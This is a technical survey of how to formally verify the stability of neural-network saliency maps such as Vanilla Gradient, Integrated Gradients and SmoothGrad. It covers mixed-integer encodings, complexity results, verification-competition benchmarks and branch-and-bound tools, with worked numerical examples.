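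The remedy is to run the software's own backward pass on every input that the solver returns. Requiring z ≤ −0.000001 for a unit that is off would prevent this false alarm, but it would leave a gap in the proof by excluding inputs with z between −0.000001 and 0, where the real map is (0, 0).

Allowing both values can also reveal a real fault that a purely mathematical analysis would miss. Consider

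max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

This function equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, both units receive 0, and backpropagation returns a slope of 0 if it treats such units as off, or 2 if it treats them as on. The encoding allows both values, so the solver finds the change that a user of the software would see.

Rounding also causes trouble for inputs near the border. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how this annual contest for verifiers now checks counterexamples. A counterexample's input must satisfy the input constraints exactly, but the organisers don't penalise a tool if the network's output misses its constraint by up to 0.0001. That tolerance suits class scores, which a small rounding error usually changes only slightly, but not Vanilla Gradient, where a rounding error that moves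 z across 0 can change a score in the map by the full height of a jump.

### How hard the problem is

Checking whether a ReLU network can violate a property of its output is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method that always finds one or shows that none exists would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, none of which has a known one. One of these problems is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of clauses like "A or not B or C".

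A benchmark in the competition, SAT ReLU, turns 3-SAT formulas into networks. Its designer knows in advance whether each formula can be satisfied, so the benchmark can expose verifiers that give wrong answers. The construction uses one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause "A or not B or C", a suitable unit is

max(0, 1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

It outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The inputs could also take fractional values, so for each variable the network computes its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1:

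max(0, A) − max(0, 2A − 1)

An input satisfies the formula when all the clause units and all the distances are 0. A verifier that can decide whether such an input exists can also solve 3-SAT.

A small extension shows that stability of Vanilla Gradient is just as hard. Let C be the sum of the clause units and R the sum of the distances, and take the class score

max(0, 1/2 − C − R)

If some choice of values satisfies the formula, the score at those values is 1/2. If none does, C + R is at least 1 for every input. When we round each of the input's values to the nearer of 0 and 1, at least one clause is false. Fractional values can lower that clause's unit, but their distances from the rounded values make up the difference in the sum. The outer unit is therefore off everywhere, and the map is all zeros.

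Suppose the box lets every input range from 0 to 1. At the centre, where every input is 0.5, the distances alone add up to at least 1.5 if the clauses contain three different variables, so the map is all zeros. If the formula can be satisfied, the class score rises from 0 at the centre to 1/2 at the satisfying values, so the map must contain a nonzero score somewhere in the box. Every weight is a whole number, so that score is at least 1 in absolute value. If each score may change by at most 0.5, the map is therefore unstable exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

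This result concerns the worst case, and many real problems are much easier because most units can't switch inside a small box. The Relusplitter benchmark in the same competition supports this explanation. To make the same property harder to prove, it rewrites a network so that more units can switch but the network still computes the same function.

### Smooth activations and softmax

The encoding requires each unit to multiply the gradient by one of finitely many numbers. Leaky ReLU meets this requirement because it multiplies by 1 or by a small constant such as 0.01. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, only needs yes/no variables to record which value was largest.

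Smooth activation functions do break it. If softplus with β = 10 replaces the ReLU in the running network, each score in the map becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−10(x1 + x2 − 1)))

Over the box around (0.6, 0.6), this slope takes every value from 0.12 to just under 1. No finite set of yes/no variables can represent all these values exactly. In a deeper network, the backward pass also multiplies such slopes together, and the inequalities for p = d × s don't apply when neither factor is restricted to 0 and 1.

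Marabou can likewise encode piecewise linear constraints exactly, but it has to replace other non-linear constraints with a relaxation when it passes them to a mixed-integer solver. For sigmoid and tanh, it can refine the relaxation step by step around false counterexamples. A proof from a relaxation is still sound, but the verifier may fail to determine whether the property holds.

A softmax at the output causes the same trouble even if all the hidden units are ReLUs. Suppose the running network's score f competes with a second class that always scores 0. The probability of the first class is q = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and when the unit is on, both partial derivatives of q equal q × (1 − q). At (1, 1) they are 0.197. Within the box of radius 0.2 they range from 0.229 at (0.8, 0.8) to 0.159 at (1.2, 1.2), although the activation pattern never changes and the map of the raw score is (1, 1) throughout.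 Someone who wants an exact proof should therefore explain the raw class score and not present the result as a guarantee about the map of the probability.

### Saliency-robustness

The encoding can also express saliency-robustness, a property introduced by Le and colleagues, which requires every input with a certain Vanilla Gradient map to receive a certain class. The inequalities on the map become part of the precondition, and the negated property is that a different class has the highest score. Saliency-robustness needs no original input or box around one, so it can cover inputs that lie far apart.

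In the running network, the map is (1, 1) only where the unit is on and f is positive. If the second class always scores 0, this map therefore guarantees that the class with score f wins, except for ties on the border. If the second class always scores 0.1, the map no longer guarantees this, because the input (0.52, 0.52) has the map (1, 1) but a score f of only 0.04.

Neither saliency-robustness nor stability implies the other. With a second class whose score is fixed at 0, the network satisfies saliency-robustness in this sense, although its map is unstable around (0.6, 0.6). Without the ReLU, the score x1 + x2 − 1 has the map (1, 1) at every input, so the map is stable. But the predicted class depends on which side of the line x1 + x2 = 1 the input lies, which cannot be determined from the map.

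Le and colleagues solved these problems with a method that combines the verifiers Marabou and CROWN. CROWN replaces each ReLU that might switch with one straight line above it and one below, and works backwards through the network to get bounds in terms of the input features alone. For the three-unit network above, it finds that the outer unit receives 4x − 3x = x, which immediately proves that the unit is on. CROWN runs fast on graphics processors, but on its own it gives no answer when the lines are too loose. Marabou's case analysis always reaches an answer, given enough time. Marabou 2.0 also runs a CROWN-style analysis by default at each step of its search, because tighter bounds rule out more cases.

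On a synthetic dataset and MNIST, Le and colleagues found that Vanilla Gradient was surprisingly effective as a certificate for the predicted class. This suggests that the map carries real information about the decision, which is encouraging for people who use it to check a classifier. But handwritten digits are an easy test, and the finding does not cover how much the map changes between neighbouring images.

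*Verifying Explanations for Neural Networks* (2024), a related thesis from the University of Waterloo, gives the reasons for changing the property. Verifiers usually prove that the class stays the same in a small box around an image. The thesis argues that these boxes are minuscule compared with the input space, partly because the tools are slow and partly because the property has inherent limits. Explanations are available for any input, but they are hard to judge because a convincing map may merely reproduce the image. Proving a relationship between the map and the class addresses both problems.

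### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues had used activation patterns in a similar way in 2023. Instead of a box, the precondition lists some units and whether each must be on or off, and the verifier has to show that every matching input receives the same class. In the running network, the precondition "the unit is on" describes the whole half-plane above x1 + x2 = 1, which is larger than any box. A network with many units needs a longer list, and the user can also add a box. According to the thesis, adding activation patterns to the usual property let existing tools verify larger regions. One reason is that each listed unit has a fixed d in the encoding, so the solver has one fewer choice.

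According to the thesis, even these easier properties became difficult to verify as networks grew, which led to work on splitting the solver's case analysis across many computers.

### Proving how far an image can change

For changes that depend on only a few parameters, such as brightness, traversing the activation regions can be simpler than solving a mixed-integer problem. Munakata and colleagues take this approach. They specify how the map should change, for instance by shifting along with the image, and compute the range of parameters over which the difference between the actual and expected change stays below a threshold. This gives a range of permitted changes instead of a yes-or-no answer for a fixed box.

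The running network can illustrate this with two parameters. Start at (0.6, 0.6), brighten both features by b and darken the second feature by c. The unit receives

z = 0.2 + 2b − c

The map is (1, 1) as long as c is less than 0.2 + 2b. If only the brightness changes, it can fall by any amount less than 0.1 without changing the map. If the patch darkens the second feature by 0.3, the image must also brighten by more than 0.05 to keep the same map.

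In a large network, many units might switch, and each adds a border to this two-parameter space. Munakata and colleagues therefore focus on the outermost boundary of the stable range. Using two parameters usually reduces computation because there are far fewer regions than in a box with a separate dimension for each pixel, but the guarantee covers only changes that those two parameters can describe.

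### How large a network verifiers can handle

The competition results are the best current evidence of the scale verifiers can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams, and eleven entered in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

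The table gives the highest number of problems that any single tool solved on each of four of the benchmarks. In every problem, the tool has to determine whether the output behaves correctly over a set of inputs.

| Benchmark | Networks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 300 units, 5 input features | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA, small images | 7 layers of 250 units | 25 | 127 | 28 |
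| CIFAR-100, small colour images | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Challenging Certified Training, small colour images | Six convolutional networks | 27 | 11 | 22 |

When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu problems, some took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all of them with a time limit of about two minutes per problem. The CIFAR-100 results are harder to interpret. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark and used CROWN to train the networks, which tends to make them easier to verify. But the team also removed the images that plain CROWN could handle, which made the benchmark harder.

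The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how difficult verification will be. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A change to one pixel may leave most units unable to switch. By contrast, the competition's two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

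Many of the proofs depend on branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN-style bounds without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Even with branching, networks trained for provable robustness can take too long to verify. The designer of the Challenging Certified Training benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems while preparing it, and 2,994 of them hit the time limit of 1,000 seconds.

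These figures are probably optimistic for saliency maps, because the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe set conditions on outputs, not gradients. Encoding the backward pass needs no extra yes/no variables, but it adds constraints for every unit, and their relaxation becomes loose when many later units are undecided. Bounding the whole map may also take two runs per input feature.

Encoding stability around one image takes only one copy of the network, because the original map is a list of known numbers. Encoding a claim about every pair of neighbouring images would take two copies, one for each image. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification format the competition introduced in 2026, can express properties that involve several copies of a network, which its predecessor could not.

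The verifier itself may also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Users can easily detect an error in a counterexample by computing the map, but they can't detect a false proof this way. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

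## Why the encoding does not carry over to Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

The Vanilla Gradient encoding works because the gradient is constant in each activation region, so the solver only has to determine which units are on. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad average gradients from many regions. Non-linearity, the usual explanation, can't fully account for why the encoding doesn't extend to them, because Vanilla Gradient is non-linear too. In the running network, f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), it jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1) where x1 + x2 = 1. A mixed-integer linear encoding only requires a map made of finitely many linear pieces, and the map can be discontinuous.

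Whether Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad meet this requirement depends on the version. The table covers ReLU networks whose users explain a raw class score.

| Map | Exact description | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | Linear constraints with yes/no variables | Cost |
| Integrated Gradients, sum of m steps | The same, with m copies of the network | Cost |
| Integrated Gradients, exact integral | Polynomial constraints | No exact linear encoding, and polynomial solvers are slow |
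| SmoothGrad, n frozen noise vectors | Linear constraints, with n copies of the network | Cost |
| SmoothGrad, fresh noise | A random map | The stability property has no yes-or-no answer |
| SmoothGrad, expected map | Probabilities of activation regions under normal noise | No closed formula for deep networks |

### The crossing point moves with the input

For a fixed input, a program can compute Integrated Gradients exactly because it can find every point where the line from the baseline crosses a border. A verifier has to treat the input x as a variable. Suppose a unit receives w·y + b at a point y. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline x′ to x, it receives w·x′ + b + α × w·(x − x′). Setting this to zero gives the crossing point:

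α = −(w·x′ + b) / (w·(x − x′))

The numerator is a fixed number, but the denominator contains x, so the crossing moves whenever w·x changes. In the running network with baseline (0, 0), α is 1/(x1 + x2), and this fraction appears in the score of x1:

x1 − x1/(x1 + x2)

In the box of radius 0.2 around (1, 1), this score rises with both features, from 0.3 at (0.8, 0.8) to 0.7 at (1.2, 1.2), although Vanilla Gradient stays at (1, 1) because the activation pattern at the input never changes. Part of the variation in the score comes from the factor x1, and the rest comes from the crossing, which moves with the input.

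No number of yes/no variables can capture this score exactly. Once the solver has fixed them all, only linear inequalities remain, so finitely many choices can produce only finitely many straight pieces. With x2 = 1, the score is x1²/(x1 + 1), which is curved everywhere. At x1 = 0.8, 1 and 1.2, it equals 0.3556, 0.5 and 0.6545, while a straight line between the outer two points would give 0.5051 at x1 = 1. Because the curvature is slight, a linear approximation can still be close.

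In a deeper network, w and b also depend on which earlier units are on. For a fixed sequence of activation patterns along the line, every crossing still has the form above. The score is then xᵢ − x′ᵢ times a weighted sum of these fractions. Written over a common denominator, the score is a ratio of polynomials, and with 100 crossings its numerator can have degree 101.

The sequence of patterns changes with x as well. Take the network

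max(0, max(0, x1 − 0.4) − max(0, x2 − 0.4))

with baseline (0, 0). For the input (1, 0.8), the first inner unit switches on 40 percent of the way along the line and the second at 50 percent. The outer unit switches on together with the first inner unit, and the map is (0.6, −0.4). For the input (0.8, 1), the inner units switch on in the opposite order. The outer unit then never switches on, and the map is (0, 0). A verifier therefore needs a different formula for each possible sequence.

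This network's exact Integrated Gradients map also has a jump. Near (1, 1), inputs with x1 slightly larger than x2 have maps close to (0.6, −0.6), while inputs with x1 slightly smaller have the map (0, 0). When x1 = x2, part of the line to the input runs along the outer unit's border, where the crossing formula gives 0/0. Averaging gradients along a line therefore doesn't guarantee a continuous map, even though the class score is continuous.

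### What polynomial solvers can do

Multiplying by the denominators turns a violation of stability into polynomial inequalities. In the running network, the score of x1 at (1, 1) is 0.5. To prove that it never rises by more than 0.2 in the box, a verifier has to show that no point satisfies

x1 − x1/(x1 + x2) > 0.7

Since x1 + x2 is positive, this is the same as

(x1 − 0.7)(x1 + x2) − x1 > 0

The left side grows with x2, so it is largest at x2 = 1.2, where it equals (x1 − 1.2)(x1 + 0.7). This is never positive when x1 is at most 1.2, which rules out an upward violation. For a fall of more than 0.2, the same steps give (x1 − 0.8)(x1 + 0.3) < 0, which is impossible when x1 is at least 0.8.

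Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) explain in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that statements about real numbers using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine in finitely many steps whether they are true. A ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns, so the stability of the exact Integrated Gradients map is decidable if the weights, the baseline and the perturbation set have exact rational descriptions.

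The problem is running time, because the standard decision procedure for non-linear real arithmetic takes doubly exponential time, as Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) note in *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*. A procedure that takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps for n variables, for example, needs more than four billion steps at n = 5, and an MNIST image has 784 features. There are singly exponential procedures for deciding only whether a solution exists, which is enough for stability, but general solvers don't rely on them in practice.

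A user can keep every constraint at degree 2 by making each crossing α a variable and adding the equation α × w·(x − x′) = −(w·x′ + b). But each crossing then adds a variable, which also increases the computation needed.

The exact problem is much easier when the perturbation has only one parameter, such as brightness. The lines from the baseline to all the permitted inputs then fill a triangle, which the borders cut into polygons. A program can list the polygons and find the ranges of the parameter over which the sequence of crossings stays the same. Within each range, every score is a ratio of polynomials in one variable, so its largest and smallest values are routine to calculate. For example, if the perturbation darkens the second feature of (1, 1) by c, the first feature's score for the network in the running example is 1 − 1/(2 − c), which falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.444 as c goes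 from 0 to 0.2.

### Using Integrated Gradients to choose what to encode

Sahoo and colleagues combined Integrated Gradients with a solver while avoiding non-linear arithmetic. Their method, SMUG, explains one fixed image. Ordinary software first computes Integrated Gradients scores for the outputs of the first-layer units, treating these outputs as the input to the rest of the network. SMUG keeps the k units with the highest positive scores. A solver then looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps these units active when all other pixels are set to zero.

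This search is linear because the image and the Integrated Gradients scores are fixed before the solver starts. The only unknowns are the yes/no choices of which pixels to keep, and the value that each first-layer unit receives is a weighted sum of those choices. The encoding leaves out the deeper layers. For the final map, SMUG scores each kept pixel by adding up the Integrated Gradients scores of the selected units that depend on it.

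On ImageNet photographs, Sahoo and colleagues kept 3,000 units and let each yes/no variable stand for a block of 4 by 4 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image needed 3,136 variables. The resulting masks covered 17 percent of the image on average. They also tried encoding an entire MNIST network with 32 hidden units. Z3, a general-purpose solver, found the smallest mask for only 41 of 100 images and returned "unknown" for the rest, which shows why they encoded only the first layer. However, finding a smallest mask is a different task from proving stability, and verifiers built for neural networks can handle much larger networks.

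SMUG uses a solver to produce a saliency map, but it does not verify the map. Its constraints describe a single image, so they imply nothing about the map of a neighbouring image. Even for one image, the smallest mask may not be unique. In the running network at (1.2, 1.2), either feature alone keeps the unit on, since 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 > 0. The solver can therefore correctly return either a mask that keeps only x1 or one that keeps only x2.

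### An exact encoding of the sum

Software usually computes a sum over m points instead of the integral, which removes the moving crossing. Each point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) is a linear function of x, because k/m and x′ are fixed. A user can write one copy of the network for each point, with its own yes/no variables, and encode the m gradients as for Vanilla Gradient.

The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ still multiplies each partial derivative, so the score looks like a product of two variables. Changing the backward pass removes this product. This derivation is direct and does not come from a published paper. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute exact maps for fixed inputs, and SMUG encodes a different problem, so neither provides an encoding for comparison.

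Backpropagation is linear in its starting value. If it starts from t instead of 1, every gradient on the way back is t times as large. So for feature i, the backward pass can start from

t = xᵢ − x′ᵢ

In the last hidden layer, a unit with output weight v then receives the gradient s = v × t, which is linear in x. It passes back p = d × s, where d is 0 or 1. The inequalities from the Vanilla Gradient encoding describe this product exactly, once the bound M on the size of s is multiplied by the largest value of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| in the perturbation set. The earlier layers work the same way, so the backward pass computes (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at feature i using only products with a factor of 0 or 1. The score that the software reports is the average of these results over the m copies.

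In the running network with m = 5, the unit in copy k receives (k/5)(x1 + x2) − 1. Over the box of radius 0.2 around (1, 1), this value has the following ranges.

| Copy | Range of z | State of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.68 to −0.52 | Off |
| 2 | −0.36 to −0.04 | Off |
| 3 | −0.04 to 0.44 | Undecided |
| 4 | 0.28 to 0.92 | On |
| 5 | 0.60 to 1.40 | On |

Only copy 3 needs a yes/no variable, d. Its contribution to the score of x1 is q = d × x1, which four inequalities describe:

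−1.2 × d ≤ q ≤ 1.2 × d

x1 − 1.2 × (1 − d) ≤ q ≤ x1 + 1.2 × (1 − d)

The score is (q + 2 × x1)/5, which equals 0.6 × x1 if d = 1 and 0.4 × x1 if d = 0. At (1, 1) it is 0.6. The solver finds a maximum of 0.72 at x1 = 1.2 and a minimum of 0.32 at (0.8, 0.8), so the score changes by at most 0.28 from its value at (1, 1).

Left-hand sums and the trapezoidal rule fit this encoding too, because they only change the sample points or give them different fixed weights. Unevenly spaced points also work if their positions are fixed in advance. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest that their exact method could help design sums with uneven spacing. But if the software adapted the spacing to each image, the points would no longer be linear functions of x, and the original difficulty would return.

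Even the exact integral has a linear encoding if the network's weighted sums have no added constants and the baseline is zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number then never switches a unit on or off, so the gradient is constant along the whole line and the exact score is xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. The encoding needs only one copy of the network and the scaled backward pass. Multiplying by the input is therefore not what makes exact Integrated Gradients hard to encode.

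### What the copies cost

With 50 steps and 1,000 ReLUs, the encoding has up to 50,000 yes/no variables, compared with up to 1,000 for Vanilla Gradient. All features share these variables, but the scaled backward pass starts from a different value for each feature. Encoding the whole map of an MNIST image as a single problem therefore takes 784 × 50 = 39,200 scaled backward passes. Encoding one feature at a time takes 50 per problem but, as with Vanilla Gradient, needs two problems per feature.

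The actual number of undecided variables is often smaller, because when the input moves, the k-th sample point moves only k/m as far. The halfway point stays in a box of half the radius, and points near the baseline hardly move. In the network from the running example, with 50 steps, only copies 21 to 31 have an undecided unit over the box around (1, 1).

The copies also depend on one another. The value that a first-layer unit receives changes linearly along the line, so the unit switches at most once. If it is off at the baseline and on in copy 25, it must be on in copies 26 to 50. Constraints enforcing this leave 12 combinations for the 11 undecided copies in the example, instead of 2¹¹ = 2,048. Units in later layers can switch more than once along the line, so these constraints apply only to the first layer.

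The remaining problem can still be too hard for a verifier. Branch and bound must choose which unit to split next, and a poor choice wastes computation. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives an example in which the unit with the wider input range is the worse one to split. One unit's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. At the false counterexample that blocks the proof, the relaxation overestimates the first unit's output by 1 and the second's by 2, so splitting the second removes more of the error. The paper's method uses such false counterexamples to choose the splits, and it reduced search time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

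When the encoding contains many copies of the network, splitting on one unit directly fixes that unit in only one copy, while halving the range of an input feature tightens the bounds in every copy. Li and colleagues reject input splitting for ordinary verification because the number of pieces grows too quickly in high dimensions. But input splitting may be the better choice for Integrated Gradients when only a few features or the brightness can change.

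### What a proof about the sum leaves out

A proof from this encoding applies to the m-step sum, not to the integral. In the five-step example, the sum changes by up to 0.28 in the box around (1, 1), while the exact score changes by at most 0.2. If the limit on the change is 0.25, the exact map is stable but the software's map is not. Unlike the exact map, the sum jumps when the third sample point crosses the border, because the score of x1 switches between 0.4 × x1 and 0.6 × x1.

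The approximation can also stay constant while the exact scores change. A left-hand sum with two steps samples the baseline and the halfway point. In the box of radius 0.15 around (0.8, 0.8), the unit is off at both points for every input, so the computed map is always (0, 0). A verifier correctly certifies that this map never changes, but each exact score ranges from 0.15 to 0.45 over the box.

A guarantee for the sum extends to the integral only with a bound on the integration error. If the approximate and exact maps differ by at most e in each score at every input in the box, the exact map changes by at most the proven amount plus 2e. In the running network with a 50-step right-hand sum, e is at most 1.2/50 = 0.024, so the extra term is at most 0.048. For a large network, the bound has to hold at infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measured step counts are averages over test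 images, so they help in choosing m but don't give this bound.

Whether a proof should cover the finite sum or the exact integral depends on the claim. If a hospital's software shows a doctor a map computed in 50 steps, the proof should cover that sum, including its approximation error. A claim that relies on completeness or another axiom needs a proof about the integral.

### SmoothGrad with frozen noise

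SmoothGrad with frozen noise is easier to encode than the Integrated Gradients sum. Each copy of the network receives x + ε, where ε is a fixed noise vector, so the noise only changes the constants in the first layer. The score has no factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so one ordinary backward pass per copy gives the scores of all the features. With 50 noise vectors and 1,000 ReLUs, the encoding again has up to 50,000 yes/no variables. But every copy moves as far as the input does, so the number of undecided variables doesn't fall as it does for copies near a baseline.

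In the earlier example, the entries of the four noise vectors add up to 0.2, −0.4, 0.9 and −1.2. Over the box of radius 0.2 around (1, 1), the unit is on in the first three copies. In the fourth, it receives x1 + x2 − 2.2, which ranges from −0.6 to 0.2, so the solver has to consider both states. The SmoothGrad map is (0.75, 0.75) at the centre and (1, 1) at (1.2, 1.2), so it violates a limit of 0.2 on the change, although Vanilla Gradient is constant in this box.

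The answer depends on the noise vectors. If the entries of the fourth vector had added up to −1.5, the unit in that copy would be off throughout the box and the map would be exactly constant. A certificate for frozen noise should therefore include the noise vectors. Someone who can try many random seeds could also pick one that happens to pass.

Smoothing an Integrated Gradients sum requires a separate copy of the network for each step under each noise vector. With 50 frozen noise vectors and 50 steps each, the encoding needs 2,500 copies of the network, so 1,000 ReLUs become up to 2.5 million yes/no variables.

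### Why fresh noise has no yes-or-no answer

The definition of SmoothGrad that Adebayo and colleagues use requires independent draws from a normal distribution, but it does not specify whether the maps of two inputs share the same draws. If the software draws new noise for every map, a claim such as "the map changes by at most 0.2" can be true on some runs and false on others.

Requiring the property to hold on every possible run doesn't help, because normal noise is unbounded. There is always some chance that every noisy copy of one input switches the unit on and every noisy copy of the other leaves it off. So in the example network, no limit below 1 holds on every run, whatever the inputs, noise level or number of copies. A limit of 1 always holds, but only because the scores lie between 0 and 1.

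A well-defined stability property for SmoothGrad must fix the noise, refer to the expected map, or hold with a stated probability. For example, *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) develops certificates for a sparsified SmoothGrad. If the property is probabilistic, its definition should also specify whether the probability applies to each neighbouring input separately or to all of them at once, because a 1 percent chance of failure at each input can still mean that some input in the box fails on nearly every run.

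### The expected map and the volumes it needs

The expected SmoothGrad map of the running network has a short formula in terms of Φ, the normal distribution function. So does the expected map of any network with a single hidden layer. If unit j receives zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ and has output weight vⱼ, the expected score of feature i is

Σⱼ vⱼ × wⱼᵢ × Φ(zⱼ/(σ‖wⱼ‖))

In the expected map of a one-layer ReLU network, each unit contributes its usual gradient multiplied by the probability that noise leaves it on. The map is therefore itself a one-layer network, with the S-shaped function Φ in place of the ReLU. Verifying it is about as hard as verifying the output of an ordinary one-layer network with smooth units.

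A deeper network has no such formula. Its gradient depends on combinations of units, so the expected map is a sum over activation regions of each region's gradient times the probability that x + ε lands there. Each region is a polyhedron, and its probability is its volume weighted by the Gaussian density of the noise. For a region with one border, Φ gives the probability. If two borders meet at an angle of 60 degrees and x is at the corner, the probability is 60/360 by symmetry. But once x moves away from the corner, computing the probability generally requires numerical integration. An image classifier's regions can have hundreds of borders in hundreds of dimensions, and there may be far too many regions to list.

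The expected map is also the gradient of a blurred network, but this does not make the map easier to compute exactly, because computing the exact blurred class score requires an average over the same regions.

### Exponential functions and an open problem

It is also unknown whether a complete verifier can exist for some networks with smooth functions. In the 1950s, the logician Alfred Tarski asked whether arithmetic on the real numbers remains decidable once it includes the exponential function, and nobody has answered this. Isac and colleagues proved that verification of networks with a certain set of smooth units is decidable exactly when the answer to Tarski's question is yes. Those units are the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and NLReLU, which outputs ln(max(0, z) + 1). The networks can also contain ReLUs.

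One direction of the proof translates a network into arithmetic. For a sigmoid with input z and output y, it uses the equation

(e^z + 1) × y = e^z

so a method for arithmetic with exponentials would also verify the network. The translation extends to gradients, because the slope of a sigmoid is y × (1 − y). It therefore covers Vanilla Gradient, m-step Integrated Gradients and frozen-noise SmoothGrad on sigmoid networks. It covers softmax probabilities as well.

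The other direction builds arithmetic out of network units. For any x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 × tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln(x)

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverses of the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, and NLReLU supplies the term ln(1 + x). At x = 0.5, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to ln(0.5) = −0.693. Once logarithms are available, ln(a) + ln(b) = ln(ab) turns addition into multiplication. Constraints on such networks can therefore express any polynomial equation, and exponentials too.

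This direction depends on NLReLU, which few networks use, so the full equivalence is unproven for ordinary sigmoid networks. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on their parameters. Neither result covers the expected SmoothGrad map, because Φ is an integral of an exponential function and cannot be written as a finite formula using only exponentials and arithmetic.

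The obstacle largely disappears if the user accepts a small tolerance. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that finding a network's largest output to within a fixed error is NP-complete for units such as the ReLU and the sigmoid. *Verisig* similarly relaxes every constraint by a small amount, which makes the sigmoid problem decidable for any number of layers. For a saliency map, a tolerant verifier would either prove that no score changes by more than 0.2 or return an input at which some score changes by more than 0.199. If the largest change lies between those numbers, either answer is acceptable. This would not matter to most users, since a threshold such as 0.2 is a rough choice. Verification can still be slow, because NP-complete problems can take exponential time.

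### Branch and bound for smooth functions

Practical tools already verify networks that contain smooth functions, products and quotients. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, which extends the branch and bound of α,β-CROWN from ReLUs to other non-linear functions. Each split divides one unit's input range in two, so the straight lines bounding the function fit more tightly on each side.

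Splitting a ReLU at 0 leaves a linear function on each side, but a curved function stays curved after any split. In the exact Integrated Gradients score of the running network, the crossing is 1/s, where s = x1 + x2. Over the box around (1, 1), s ranges from 1.6 to 2.4, and a straight line through the curve's endpoints lies up to 0.021 above it. Splitting at s = 2 reduces the largest gap to 0.007 on the lower half and 0.004 on the upper half. Further splits shrink the gaps but never eliminate them. Given enough time, the verifier can usually prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may never settle one where the largest change exactly equals the limit.

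The best point to split a curve is not obvious, so GenBaB calculates good split points in advance for many possible ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table takes between 49 seconds and 13 minutes per model. To choose which unit to split, GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the final bound.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on small image classifiers for CIFAR-10. They allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 and limited each problem to 300 seconds. They removed problems that plain CROWN could prove and those for which an attack had found a counterexample.

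| Network | Problems | Proved without splitting | Proved with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 100 units, sine | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 layers of 100 units, GeLU | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| 4 layers of 500 units, GeLU | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) with 64 units | 100 | 9 | 14 |
| Vision transformer with 1 layer and 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |

The GeLU results are the most relevant to SmoothGrad because GeLU, defined as z × Φ(z), contains the same normal distribution function as the expected map. They suggest that a verifier of this type could handle the expected map of a small one-layer ReLU network, although the experiments test class scores, not saliency maps.

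For exact Integrated Gradients on a one-layer network, the necessary operations are already in the tool. If a unit receives z₀ < 0 at the baseline and z at the input, it is on for the fraction

max(0, z) / (max(0, z) − z₀)

of the line. In the running network at (1, 1), z₀ = −1 and z = 1, so the fraction is 1/2. A similar formula covers units that are on at the baseline. Multiplying these fractions by the weights and by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives the exact score, using only ReLUs, products and quotients. In a deeper network the sequence of crossings can change with the input, so no equally simple formula exists.

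The transformer's jump from 1 proof to 49 is weak evidence that splitting works well for products and quotients, because the network also contains ReLUs and splitting only those already gives 47 proofs. Splitting the other operations as well adds just two. The difference is also small on a benchmark for planning the output of power plants, which involves sines, squares and products. Splitting only ReLUs proved 21 of the 22 true problems there, and GenBaB proved all 22.

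Verifiers can also make mistakes on smooth functions. For one sigmoid network, an earlier study using Marabou reported proofs for 96 of 100 test images. Shi and colleagues found counterexamples for 8 of the 100, so at least 4 of the reported proofs appear to be false.

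## How to bound the change without an exact encoding

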